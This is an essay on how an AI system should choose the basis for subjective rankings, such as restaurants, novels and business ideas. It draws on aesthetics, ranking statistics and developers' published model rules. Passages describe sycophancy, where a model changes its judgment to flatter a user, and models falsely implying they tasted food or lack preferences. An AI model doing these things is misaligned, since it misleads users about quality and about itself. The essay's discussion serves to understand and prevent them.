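# Whose judgment an AI should express when asked to rank subjective things

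## What an AI is asked for when it is asked to rank by taste

A subjective ranking orders items by quality or appeal, where informed people can disagree without any of them being mistaken. People ask AI assistants every day to rank restaurants, novels to read, or names for a baby or a company. These assistants are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue text and answer questions. They normally give a ranking when asked, but there is more than one reasonable answer to whose judgment it should express.

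Suppose a user names five ramen shops and asks a model to rank them. The model has seen reviews of all five and has a record of earlier conversations in which the user praised light broths and complained about queues. At least three different replies are defensible.

| Place | Critics' order | Order this user would probably like | Order the model itself picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D | B |
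| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | E | C |
| 4 | D | A | E |
| 5 | E | B | D |

The critics' order is a consensus ranking, which combines the judgments of a named group such as critics or the general public. The user's likely order is based on inferred taste, meaning what a model concludes a user likes from their statements, past choices or other clues. Shop D comes first in that order because its broth is light and it has no queue. The model gives its own order when someone asks it to choose without giving it anyone else's taste to go by. That order reflects trained preferences, which are regular tendencies, acquired in training, to favour some items over others. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

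A ranking's basis is the source of judgment behind it, which here can be consensus, the user's taste or the model's own judgment. All three columns of the table can be correct at once, and the user's five-word request doesn't specify which one they want. The same ambiguity arises with novels, where prize juries may favour a long book that this reader wouldn't finish, and with business ideas, where investors and the founder may want different things.

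### Questions of fact and questions of taste

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) places requests to language models on a spectrum from "When was Netflix founded?" to "What should I name my child?" Netflix's founding date doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas no such fact determines which baby names are better than others.

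One way to tell a question of fact from a question of taste is to watch what people do when they disagree. If two people count the guests in a room and get different numbers, at least one of them has miscounted, and they count again. If they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, neither assumes the other has made a mistake. The philosopher Max Kölbel drew this contrast in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) and thought any theory of taste should account for it.

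The best-known attempt to find some order in matters of taste is David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume thought it went too far to say that all tastes are equally right. He was responding to the view that only one of a thousand opinions about a fact can be true, while a thousand different feelings about the same poem are all right, because a feeling makes no claim about anything beyond itself. Hume replied that anyone who rated John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, level with Milton would strike us as ridiculous. In his view, we believe in the equality of tastes only when the things being compared are close in merit.

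Hume defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of good judges, people with good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He illustrated delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

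The key shows that both men tasted something that was really there. It does not show that the wine was good, so the story supports less than Hume needs. It is easier to prove that an expert can detect what a dish or a book contains than that the expert likes it the right amount. Hume did see another difficulty, how to tell a good judge from a pretender. He answered that this is a question of fact, which people can argue over with evidence as they do other facts. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he held that a verdict of taste is neither true nor false, and yet that some critics' sentiments are better than others'.

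Hume also limited his proposal. Some differences in taste come from temperament, age or the customs people grew up with, and are blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding which preference is right. On these terms, ramen critics earn their authority by eating a great deal of ramen in many shops, without personal ties to the people who run them. The user's liking for light broth is a blameless difference in taste.

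### Can two people contradict each other and both be right?

Kölbel defined a faultless disagreement as a situation in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes the reverse. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them, and there may be nothing either could learn that ought to change her mind.

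There is a short argument that either Felicity or Olivia must be mistaken. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he is not, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, even if nobody can ever find out which of them made it.

One response is to deny that the two women contradict each other. Perhaps "Matisse is better" only describes somebody's preferences. Kölbel listed four things it could mean: I prefer Matisse, my standard of taste ranks him higher, my group's standard does, or the standard of the experts my society recognises does. Similarly, "Shop A is the best" could report the speaker's preference, a group's, or the critics', which roughly match the columns of the ramen table.

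Kölbel rejected all of these translations. Imagine someone who believes on Monday that Matisse is better, and also that they prefer Matisse. By Wednesday, after a day of looking at paintings, they have changed their mind. They can now sensibly say that Monday's belief about Matisse was false, while the one about their own preference was true. That would make no sense if the two beliefs had the same content. Kölbel instead made truth relative to a perspective, so that a person makes a mistake only by believing what is untrue from their own perspective. Olivia and Felicity have different perspectives, so both can be free of error.

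Philosophers have not settled whether there can be faultless disagreement, in which neither side is mistaken. Crispin Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism deflationism and faultless disagreement*, traces the term to Kölbel and asks whether the idea makes sense. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* uses a dispute about whether aubergines are tasty, and notes that the appearance of faultlessness has been used as evidence both for and against the main rival theories. Someone designing an assistant can leave the logic open. The practical point is that two well-informed people can rank the same five shops differently, and more information need not make them agree.

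Many disagreements about taste do involve an error, though. Kölbel himself gives the example of a man who ranks two film stars by looks after forgetting what one of them looked like. A diner who confuses shop C with the place next door makes the same kind of mistake.

### Most requests mix the two

Choosing a favourite colour is almost purely a matter of taste. It costs nothing, and no later event will show that blue was the wrong choice. Ranking four business ideas is partly a forecast, because each would face start-up costs and competitors and would eventually make money or fail to. Ramen and novels fall in between. Both involve taste, but price, opening hours, page count and whether the broth contains pork are facts.

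Ranking still involves taste, however many facts are available. Blumer and colleagues make this point about business plans and research ideas, which experts evaluate. Someone still has to decide how much novelty should count against the capital an idea needs. Two investors can agree on every figure in a plan and rank it differently because one cares more about novelty.

A ranking can also contain factual errors about the taste it is based on, even where that taste is beyond dispute. "The critics put A first" is false if they put B first. "You would probably like D" is a prediction, and the user may try D and dislike it. Even "I would pick B" can be inaccurate, if the same model picks A nine times out of ten when someone repeats the question.

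### Where a model's rankings come from

Developers train a language model in stages. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), pretraining supplies the candidate answers, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer, and preference optimisation teaches it which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning comes last.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe two models whose training data and intermediate versions they released in full. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter phases followed, one of 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and one that taught the model to handle long documents. For the larger model, these three phases took about 47 days, and the remaining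 stages took about 9 days in total.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good replies to example requests. This works less well for qualities such as tone or creativity because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it is hard to write a single correct response that has them. Comparing two responses is easier, so preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better by a person or by a judge model (a language model that grades or compares answers). A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model directly from the pairs. An older method first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then uses its scores in reinforcement learning.

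In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring is most clear-cut when software can check the answer, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a proof. No such test exists for a ranking of ramen shops, so its score has to come from a person's opinion or from a model that stands in for a person.

### Forced choice

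Asking a model for its ten favourite films is a poor way to learn its preferences, because it may repeat a famous list or decline to choose. Researchers more often use a forced choice, a question that makes the model pick one of two items. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, used pairs drawn from 200 films, some critics' favourites, some box-office hits and some both. They asked eight models which film in each pair they preferred and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply.

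A model forced to choose between two items always gives an answer, even if its choice depends on how the question is asked. Testers guard against this by repeating the question and varying how they ask it. Jee and Shaw shuffled which film came first. Blumer and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and in 50 different wordings, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per set of 200 pairs.

### From pairs to a ranking

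Two hundred films make 19,900 possible pairs, and Jee and Shaw put 4,000 questions to a model in each run. To get from an incomplete set of results to a full ranking they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise choices into one strength score per item. If item i has strength s_i and item j has strength s_j, then

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

With strengths of 3 and 1, the stronger item should win 3 / (3 + 1) of the time, or 75%. Only the ratio matters, so 6 and 2 give the same result.

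In practice, we start with the results and calculate the strengths from them. If shop A beats shop B in three of four comparisons, we first give both shops a strength of 1, which predicts two wins each. We then multiply each shop's strength by its actual wins divided by its predicted wins, which gives A 1.5 and B 0.5. At this 3 to 1 ratio, the formula predicts three wins for A, which matches the results, so the strengths need no further adjustment. With more shops, we have to repeat the multiplication many times before the strengths settle.

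The scores also give predictions for pairs that nobody compared. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, their strengths are 9, 3 and 1, and A should beat C 90% of the time. This assumes that all the choices fit on one scale, which they don't if A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a loop in a quarter of all triples, and Jee and Shaw found loops in 4 to 13%, depending on the model. Strength scores are also relative, so they don't show whether a film wins because the model favours it or because the model disfavours its rival.

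### How closely two rankings agree

Rank correlation is a number from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) for how closely two rankings agree. The usual version, Spearman's, takes the difference between each item's two places, squares the differences and adds them up. For n items the result is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

In the ramen table, the critics' and the model's rankings differ by one place on shops A, B, D and E and agree on C. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The correlation is −0.6 between the critics and the user, and −0.9 between the user and the model.

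A short list can match the critics' order closely by chance. Of the 120 ways to order five shops, eight have a correlation of 0.8 or better with the critics' order, so a random order has a one in fifteen chance of matching that well. Such a close match is much less likely by chance on a longer list. When Jee and Shaw ran their 200-film test five times on each model, the runs agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.93 on average. But the order was very different when they asked which film to recommend to a general audience instead of which one the model preferred.

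## How to choose between consensus, the user's taste and the model's own judgment

The two orders that Jee and Shaw got can both be good answers, because preferring a film is different from recommending it. But most people who type "rank these" don't choose their words that carefully, so a designer has to decide what the model should do when the request is ambiguous.

### Consensus

Anyone can check a claim about consensus. If a model's answer is that critics put shop A first, the user can open the reviews and count. The ranking also draws on far more meals than one person could eat. If a cook has a bad night, the shop gets one poor review out of four hundred, whereas a lone diner might have decided never to return.

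Consensus is also a sensible guess at the tastes of a user the model knows nothing about. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says that when a request is ambiguous, the model should assume the user's goals and preferences resemble those of an "average, reasonable human being". The rule is meant to avoid trivial questions and isn't specifically about taste, but when applied to rankings it points towards what most people like.

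Averaging scores to find a consensus can hide disagreement. Suppose ten diners all give one shop 7 out of 10, while another shop gets 10 from five diners and 4 from the other five. Both average 7, so a consensus ranking puts them level, even though the first is a safe choice for almost anybody and the second is a gamble. A user would want to know that before choosing between them.

The result also depends on whose scores go into the average. Imagine that 80 tourists and 20 locals have reviewed two shops:

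| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from 80 tourists | 9 | 5 |
| Average score from 20 locals | 4 | 9 |
| Average over all 100 reviewers | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Average if each group counts equally | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Shop A wins by a wide margin if every reviewer counts equally, but loses if every group counts equally. Both calculations are correct. Whoever built the ranking chose which group to favor, perhaps without noticing, and readers can't see that choice in the finished list.

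A defender of consensus can answer much of this by having the model report more than the average. "Tourists prefer A and locals prefer B" tells the user in one line that opinion is split and which group prefers what. That doesn't help with people and things missing from the record, such as a shop that opened last week or an untranslated novel. It also doesn't help a user who doesn't care what other people like.

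### The user's taste

The argument for ranking by the user's taste is that when people choose something for themselves, such as lunch, a good prediction of what they will enjoy is more useful than an accurate report of what others enjoyed. If a user can't stand rich broth, critics' love of shop A's rich broth is a reason for that user to avoid the shop.

The prediction may be poor, though. Suppose the model has concluded from earlier conversations that this user likes light broth, hates queues and wants to spend little. If each conclusion has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The user may have praised a light broth because the weather was hot, and complained about a queue because they had a train to catch. They may not notice the mistake, because the list doesn't show whether the guesses behind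 it were right.

A model that tries to work out what a user likes can also easily slip into telling them what they want to hear. Researchers have measured this behavior, called sycophancy, in many models. It is easy to confuse with personalization, because a personal ranking is supposed to adapt to the user. Whether adapting is sycophantic depends on what the model is claiming. A prediction about the user, such as "You'll probably enjoy D most", should change as the model learns more about them. But if the model changes its judgment of which of the five ramens is best made because the user mentions being a regular at D, it is flattering them.

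An advantage of forecasting what the user will like is that the user can test the forecast, for example by eating at the recommended restaurant. If the user reports back honestly, the model is rewarded for accuracy rather than flattery. This works less well for a six-hundred-page novel, which the user may abandon without telling anyone, and hardly at all for a baby's name, because the user will never find out how the second choice would have gone.

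Another objection is that predictions based on a user's past choices tend to repeat those choices. A user who sees only light broths at the top of the list may never discover that they like a thick pork one. The model can easily reduce this problem by including the best-reviewed shop of a different kind somewhere on the list and explaining why it is there.

### The model's own judgment

When someone asks "Which do you prefer?", giving the critics' order doesn't answer the question. The model will also have leanings, even if it denies them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024), a post about the personality Anthropic trains into its Claude models, makes this point about politics and values. Models pick up biases and opinions throughout training, so one that has learned to deny having any will seem more objective than it is. Similarly, a model that calls itself neutral about films but picks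 the same director nine times out of ten misinforms the user.

Users may also learn something from the model's own pick. Hume thought a good judge needs practice and wide comparison, and a large language model has processed more novels than any critic could read. Sometimes a user just wants a tie broken, and then a pick from any source will do.

But why should anyone care about a preference that may be an accident? Anthropic wrote that in character training it tried, where possible, to give Claude broad traits such as curiosity rather than narrow opinions. If so, probably nobody at the company chose Claude's preference for one film over another. It could come from reviews that were common in the training text, or from a habit that a later stage of training happened to reward.

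Human tastes also have accidental origins. A person may love a certain soup because a grandmother made it, and we don't hold that against them. A better objection to a model using its own taste is that a million users may be talking to the same model, while people's own tastes vary. Suppose two equally good ramen shops stand side by side and 10,000 visitors a year ask an assistant to pick one. Without the assistant, about 5,000 would go to each. If the model picks A nine times out of ten and people follow its advice, A gets 9,000 customers and B gets 1,000. A then collects nine times as many reviews, and a year later the consensus may favour A too. Asking another company's assistant may not help much, because models from different developers often give the same answers.

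Giving the model's own judgment only to users who ask for it reduces this effect, since most people looking for lunch don't ask which place the assistant prefers. Some of the effect remains, because even a small share of a very large number of users is a lot of people. The restriction also doesn't help if the trained preference affects rankings that are supposed to be based on something else, for example by determining which of two equally well-reviewed shops goes first.

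### Judging food without eating it

If a friend tells you that the ramen at shop B is delicious, you will assume she has eaten it. If she added "but I've never tried it", you would wonder what she meant. Philosophers of language call this the acquaintance inference, which Dilip Ninan examined in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference* (2014). A plain statement that something is tasty implies that the speaker has tasted it. "The ramen contains pork" doesn't imply this, because the speaker may have read the menu.

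"The ramen isn't delicious" suggests that the speaker has tried the ramen just as strongly as "the ramen is delicious" does. This is hard to explain if having tasted the food is simply part of what "delicious" means, because denying a sentence usually cancels implications that come from a word's meaning. "Rex is a poodle" implies that Rex is a dog, for example, but "Rex isn't a poodle" doesn't.

There are several competing explanations for why it seems wrong to call food delicious without having tasted it. One is that people should assert only what they know, and nobody can know how good a dish tastes without tasting it. Another is that calling food delicious expresses a liking, much as "yum" does, and a person can't yet have that liking for a soup they have never tried. On both accounts, a language model that calls a ramen delicious gives a false impression, because its information about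 the soup comes only from what others wrote and it has not formed a liking by eating it.

Models can easily produce sentences like "I love their tonkotsu", because they learned from text by people who eat. Anthropic describes human-like behaviour as the default for AI assistants, which would appear even if developers didn't try to instil it. Claude once promised some Anthropic employees that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The tonkotsu sentence is unremarkable by comparison, and readers are more likely to miss the false claim in it.

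Small changes in wording remove the false impression that the speaker has tasted the food. Someone who has only seen the queue outside a ramen shop can say "the ramen must be delicious", "it's apparently delicious" or "regulars find it delicious". A model can truthfully say any of these if the reviews support it.

Asking an AI to rank subjective things raises the question of whether anyone should form a view of a soup or a poem on another person's word, let alone a machine's. Philosophers call this the problem of aesthetic testimony. Kant argued in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that a hundred voices praising a poem cannot make a person find it beautiful. Richard Wollheim gave the modern version in *Art and Its Objects*. According to his acquaintance principle, judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience and can pass from one person to another only within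 very narrow limits.

Other philosophers think this goes too far. People regularly choose films on a friend's recommendation and are often glad they did. Aaron Meskin has argued that such testimony is weak because many of the people who give it are poor judges or have motives of their own, and that nothing about taste itself prevents us from learning from others. Robert Hopkins distinguishes two things a sceptic could mean, either that testimony never supplies knowledge that a painting is beautiful, or that it does but a norm still requires us to look for ourselves before we give a verdict.

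Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a user who only wants somewhere to eat lunch. Even a strict follower of Wollheim can act on a recommendation, because going to shop B doesn't involve claiming that its ramen is good. The sceptics' worry applies more to a user who adopts the model's ranking of Dostoevsky and repeats it as their own opinion. OpenAI defends its rule against steering users on related grounds, saying that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity".

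A model's first-hand access to what it ranks depends on the subject. It can't taste ramen, so it has only other people's descriptions and perhaps some photographs. The text of a famous novel was probably in its training data, along with a great deal of criticism. If the user pastes a poem into the conversation, the model has the same words a human reader would. Whether it reads the poem in the sense that matters to a critic is a separate question, but it has direct access to the poem, which it doesn't have to the taste of ramen.

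For food, the model's "own" judgment is largely a mix of other people's judgments, in proportions nobody can state. It has most of the weaknesses of consensus, and the user can't check it. A consensus ranking, if available, is nearly always a better basis for ranking restaurants.

### What developers' published rules require

In the 2024 post on Claude's character, Anthropic considered three ways for a model to deal with people who hold different views. It could adopt the views of whoever it was talking to, hold "middle" views, or have no opinions on questions of value. Anthropic rejected the first as "pandering and insincere", the second because middle views are still a single outlook, and the third because a model trained to deny having opinions would still have leanings. The company preferred to train models to be honest about the views they lean towards, while staying open-minded and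 curious about other people's.

The options for ranking by taste resemble those for moral and political questions, but some of the objections don't apply in the same way. Professing a user's politics to please them is insincere, but a model can sincerely predict that a user will like shop D because it isn't professing anything. A blend of moral theories may be nobody's considered view, but a blend of restaurant reviews is useful as long as the model presents it as a blend. The objection to denying opinions still applies, and it counts against the stock reply that an AI has no preferences.

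OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives more specific rules. By default, the model should take an objective point of view, which includes relying on evidence for factual questions. For "matters of personal preference", it should chat casually and respect individual tastes. OpenAI's example is a user who likes anchovy ice cream and asks what the model thinks of it. If someone asks for its opinion, the model should present the answer as subjective, which OpenAI distinguishes from being uncertain. "I'd pick B, though it's a matter of taste" presents the answer as subjective, whereas "I think B is the best, but I'm not sure" suggests that there is a fact the model might have got wrong.

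OpenAI's 2025 rules on sycophancy also cover taste. On subjective questions, the model can state its interpretation and assumptions and should try to give a thoughtful rationale. In one example, a user asks for an opinion of their haiku. OpenAI approves of a reply that expresses enjoyment of the poem and mentions that it departs from the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, and disapproves of one that offers only praise. The rules also forbid white lies to make someone feel better.

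OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should still be objective by default, and users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective. But the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. So it should rank this year's films from a horror fan's point of view if a user asks for that, but not just because the user has mentioned liking horror.

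The larger change for rankings concerns memory. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a new section on how models should use earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool output. The model should not use information merely because it is available, and should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is outdated or misread. A one-off request doesn't establish a lasting preference unless the user says so. The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If the user asks how the model used what it knows about them, it should answer fully and correctly.

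These rules would have caught the earlier mistake about the light broth in August, but they leave it a little unclear when the model should mention that it used remembered information. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants assumptions from memory to be visible and easy to change, so that personalisation doesn't turn into hidden steering. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which compares the new text with the old, summarises part of the same guidance as working the information in silently or naturally where possible. A reasonable way to combine the two is for the model to mention the information when it changes the answer significantly. The model needn't comment on giving prices in the user's currency, but it should say so if a remembered remark moved shop D from fourth place to first.

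Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise things the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In a ranking, it can use inferred taste to put shop D first, but it shouldn't silently remove the other four shops.

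| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a perspective | Objective by default, unless a user or developer explicitly asks otherwise | The same, and the model should not infer such a request from what people seem to want to hear |
| Remembered tastes | The model may use relevant context to settle an ambiguous request | A new section separates stated from inferred preferences, and one-off requests from lasting ones |
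| Unclear requests | Weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the bother of a question | State the assumption or ask, especially if the matter is sensitive or a mistake would be expensive |
| The model's view of what is good for the user | Mention a concern, then respect the user's decision | Help the user reflect, without treating a prediction as their decision |

Both versions describe intended behaviour. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the new version. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach anyone what to do in hard cases.

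Anthropic published its counterpart, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the gap between the two companies has, if anything, widened. For someone designing rankings, the difference matters mainly when no existing rule covers a request, such as one to rank ramen. A developer who relies on rules then has to write another, whereas one who relies on character has to trust an honest and thoughtful model to work out what the user wants.

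The rules don't cover this choice. In the anchovy example, the user has already said what they like and there is nothing to rank. The objective default doesn't help either, since an "objective" answer about five ramen shops could be the critics' order, a table of prices and broths, or no order at all. OpenAI illustrates balance with a question about whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, and the approved reply gives the advantages of each without choosing. That suits a question with a moral side, but it would annoy someone who wanted ramen shops ranked.

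In March 2026 OpenAI explained why its models follow a chain of command, an order of authority among the company, developers and users. If models were trained to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. Companies don't need to settle questions of taste either, such as which soup is best, and this is a good reason to let the user's request determine the basis for a ranking wherever it can.

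Another approach is to ask the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should respond where the ideal behaviour is subjective, and compared their views with the Model Spec. Participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to some of the disagreements. The result of such a survey is itself a consensus, so it matters who took part and what disagreement the average hides. The method would still suit ranking requests well. A developer could show people a request such as "rank these five shops", along with a critics' ranking, one based on their own taste and the model's own, and ask which they had wanted. Using their answers to set the default would be better than relying on a designer's guess.

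### A procedure for choosing the basis

The arguments so far support four steps, which the model should take in this order.

1. **If the user or developer has named a basis, use it.** "What do critics think?" calls for the critics' order even if the model is sure that this user would hate shop A.
2. **Otherwise, read the wording in context.** "Which is best for me?" asks about the user's taste, "which is the best?" usually asks about consensus, and "which is your favourite?" asks for the model's own judgment.
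3. **If the basis is still unclear, work out whether it would change the list.** Ask only if it would, and if a wrong guess would cost the user more than the question.
4. **In all other cases, choose a default and name it.** Use the user's taste if they have told the model something relevant and the choice is theirs to live with, and otherwise use consensus.

The basis a user names may be unavailable. If no critic has written about these five shops, the model should say so rather than invent a critics' order from its own preferences, and it can then offer diners' reviews. A developer can also name the basis, as in an app that always uses a guidebook's ratings. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the developer's instruction outranks the user's, but the model shouldn't mislead the user by quietly ignoring their request. In OpenAI's example, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks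 for the distance to the sun in miles. The model explains that it can't answer in miles and gives the distance in kilometres.

The second step needs common sense because people use these phrases loosely. A traveller who types "what's your favourite ramen place near the station?" almost certainly wants somewhere to eat and has no special interest in the model's preferences. People use "best" even more loosely. In a conversation about where to take a vegetarian friend tonight, "the best one" means the best for that dinner. The wording is evidence of what the user wants, but the rest of the conversation can outweigh it.

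Always asking the user first when the basis for a ranking is unclear wastes people's time. Suppose a model's default is wrong for three requests out of ten. If it always asks first, all ten users have to write an extra message. If it gives a ranking straight away and names the basis, only the three who wanted something else have to write back. Asking first makes more sense when the user might act on the wrong list before noticing the problem, or when the model itself is about to act, for example by paying a non-refundable restaurant deposit. Similarly, under OpenAI's 2025 guidance, its model should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, but ask first if a wrong assumption would do too much harm.

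### Four requests

A user may type "rank these five ramen shops" without saying on what basis. The basis would change the list a great deal, since critics put A first and this user would probably put D first. But only one lunch is at stake, so the model shouldn't ask which basis to use. It should default to the user's taste, because they have twice praised light broth and are presumably the one eating. A good reply gives the order D, C, E, A, B and opens with something like "I ranked these by your liking for light broth and short queues. Critics put A first." If the user is a food writer putting together a guide for strangers, the model should use the critics' order instead.

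"Rank Dostoevsky's novels from best to worst" is a request for consensus, because the user has asked about the books and mentioned no plans to read them. The model should say whose consensus it is reporting, since critics commonly put *The Brothers Karamazov* at or near the top, but the most popular book among general readers could be a different one. The model also has to decide what counts as a novel. Some people would leave out *Notes from Underground* because it is short, and the model should briefly mention its choice rather than ask the user.

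The answer to "Which Dostoevsky should I read first?" depends on the user. A very long book may be his greatest and still be a bad place to start, especially for someone who has told the model that they give up on long books. If the user asks for the model's favourite, the model can choose one and point to features of the text, but it should not invent memories of reading it.

**Three business ideas.** A user describes a bakery, a tutoring service and a phone app, and asks for a ranking. No consensus exists, because nobody else has seen the ideas. The model could estimate what investors usually favour, but that would be a guess about investors, and this user might be paying for everything out of savings. The model can do some of the forecasting by looking at costs and competitors. Suppose it arrives at these scores out of 10:

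| | Likely income | Safety of savings | User's enjoyment | Total, equal weights | Total, income doubled | Total, enjoyment doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 6 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 23 | 26 |
| Tutoring | 5 | 9 | 5 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| App | 9 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 20 |

With the same scores, tutoring ranks first if the three qualities count equally, the app if income counts double, and the bakery if enjoyment counts double. The ranking therefore depends on the user's priorities, and a mistake could cost them their savings, so the request justifies a question. The model can give the equal-weights ranking, explain that it is provisional, and ask which of the three qualities matters most.

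The user's excitement about an idea is good evidence that they would enjoy it, but no evidence that the bakery will make money. The model therefore shouldn't rank an idea first just because the user sounds most excited about it.

When a user pastes in three poems and asks "Which of these poems do you like?", they are asking for the model's own judgment. The model has the full text of all three, so it can pick one and give a reason that the user can check against the page, such as a last line that changes the meaning of the first. Reporting the critics' view wouldn't answer the question, even if the poems were famous, and neither would a lecture on whether machines can like things. It is enough to say "I'd pick the second." Saying "It moved me to tears" would claim too much, and OpenAI's rules advise against confident claims that the model has or lacks subjective experience.

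If the user then reveals that they wrote the third poem, the model should keep its original pick. It can add what it thinks works in the third poem and what would improve it. If the user then asks which poem to send to a magazine, the model should switch to predicting the editor's taste, because an editor will be judging the poem.

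## How to build a ranking from consensus

To rank by consensus, a model has to choose a group, collect the group's judgments, combine them into one order and report how much the group disagrees. Each step can change the list, even when nobody makes a mistake.

### Naming the group

Jee and Shaw drew the 200 films in their test from two lists. One was *They Shoot Pictures, Don't They?*, which merges decades of critics' ballots into a top 1,000. The other was Box Office Mojo's list of the highest-earning films worldwide. Only 40 films appeared on both. If a model labels a film ranking "the consensus," the user can't tell which list it reflects.

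Attributing a ranking to "diners" is also too vague. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) cites research by Li and Hecht, who found that the same restaurants get different ratings on Yelp and Google Maps, and that the two sites' top-ten lists for a city barely overlap. A model using one site's ratings should name the site.

The right group to consult depends on what the user will do with the ranking. Someone choosing lunch needs other diners' opinions, while someone planning a film course probably needs critics'. Experts aren't always the better choice. WU Vienna's *Crowd wisdom* (2024) describes a study of classical music competitions in which audiences predicted performers' later success better than expert juries did, and were less biased about performers' origin and gender. Later success depends partly on pleasing audiences, so the result doesn't prove that audiences judge playing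 better.

### Collecting the judgments

A consensus is more informative when people formed their opinions separately. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested what happens when people can see what others chose. On the researchers' website, 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

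The same song could do well in one of the eight worlds and badly in another, so downloads did not simply measure how good the songs were. In every world, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was also wider than among participants who saw no counts. The songs that did best without counts rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

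In a second version, the songs appeared in order of downloads, and success became even more unequal and harder to predict. The most downloaded songs also had the best places on the page, so this version can't separate the effect of popularity from the effect of position. In the first version, each participant saw the songs in a randomly arranged grid, so the download counts alone must have made the difference.

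Sales, downloads and numbers of reviews depend partly on which items got early attention. Average scores are a better guide to quality, though someone who sees a shop's 4.8 stars before rating it isn't judging independently either. The model should also check for copied opinions, and count ten travel blogs that repeat one guidebook's list as a single judgment.

The number of reviews still helps show how far to trust an average. Suppose shop D averages 4.8 stars from 6 reviews, shop A averages 4.6 from 2,000, and the average shop in the city gets 4.2. A common correction adds the same number of imaginary reviews, at the city's average, to every shop. With 20 imaginary reviews, D falls to 4.34 and A stays at 4.60. With only two, D would still lead at 4.65, so whoever builds the ranking has to decide how much evidence a new shop needs.

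### Combining them into one order

Suppose nine diners have each ranked three dishes.

| Number of diners | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The simplest rule counts first choices. The Borda count gives each dish two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. A third rule compares the dishes two at a time to find which one most diners prefer.

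| Rule | Result | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | A 4, B 3, C 2 | A, B, C |
| Borda count | B 12, A 8, C 7 | B, A, C |
| Head-to-head majorities | B beats A 5–4 and C 7–2; C beats A 5–4 | B, C, A |

Four of nine diners like dish A best and the other five like it least, so it comes first, second or last depending on the rule used to combine their rankings. Counting only first choices leaves out the five last-place rankings.

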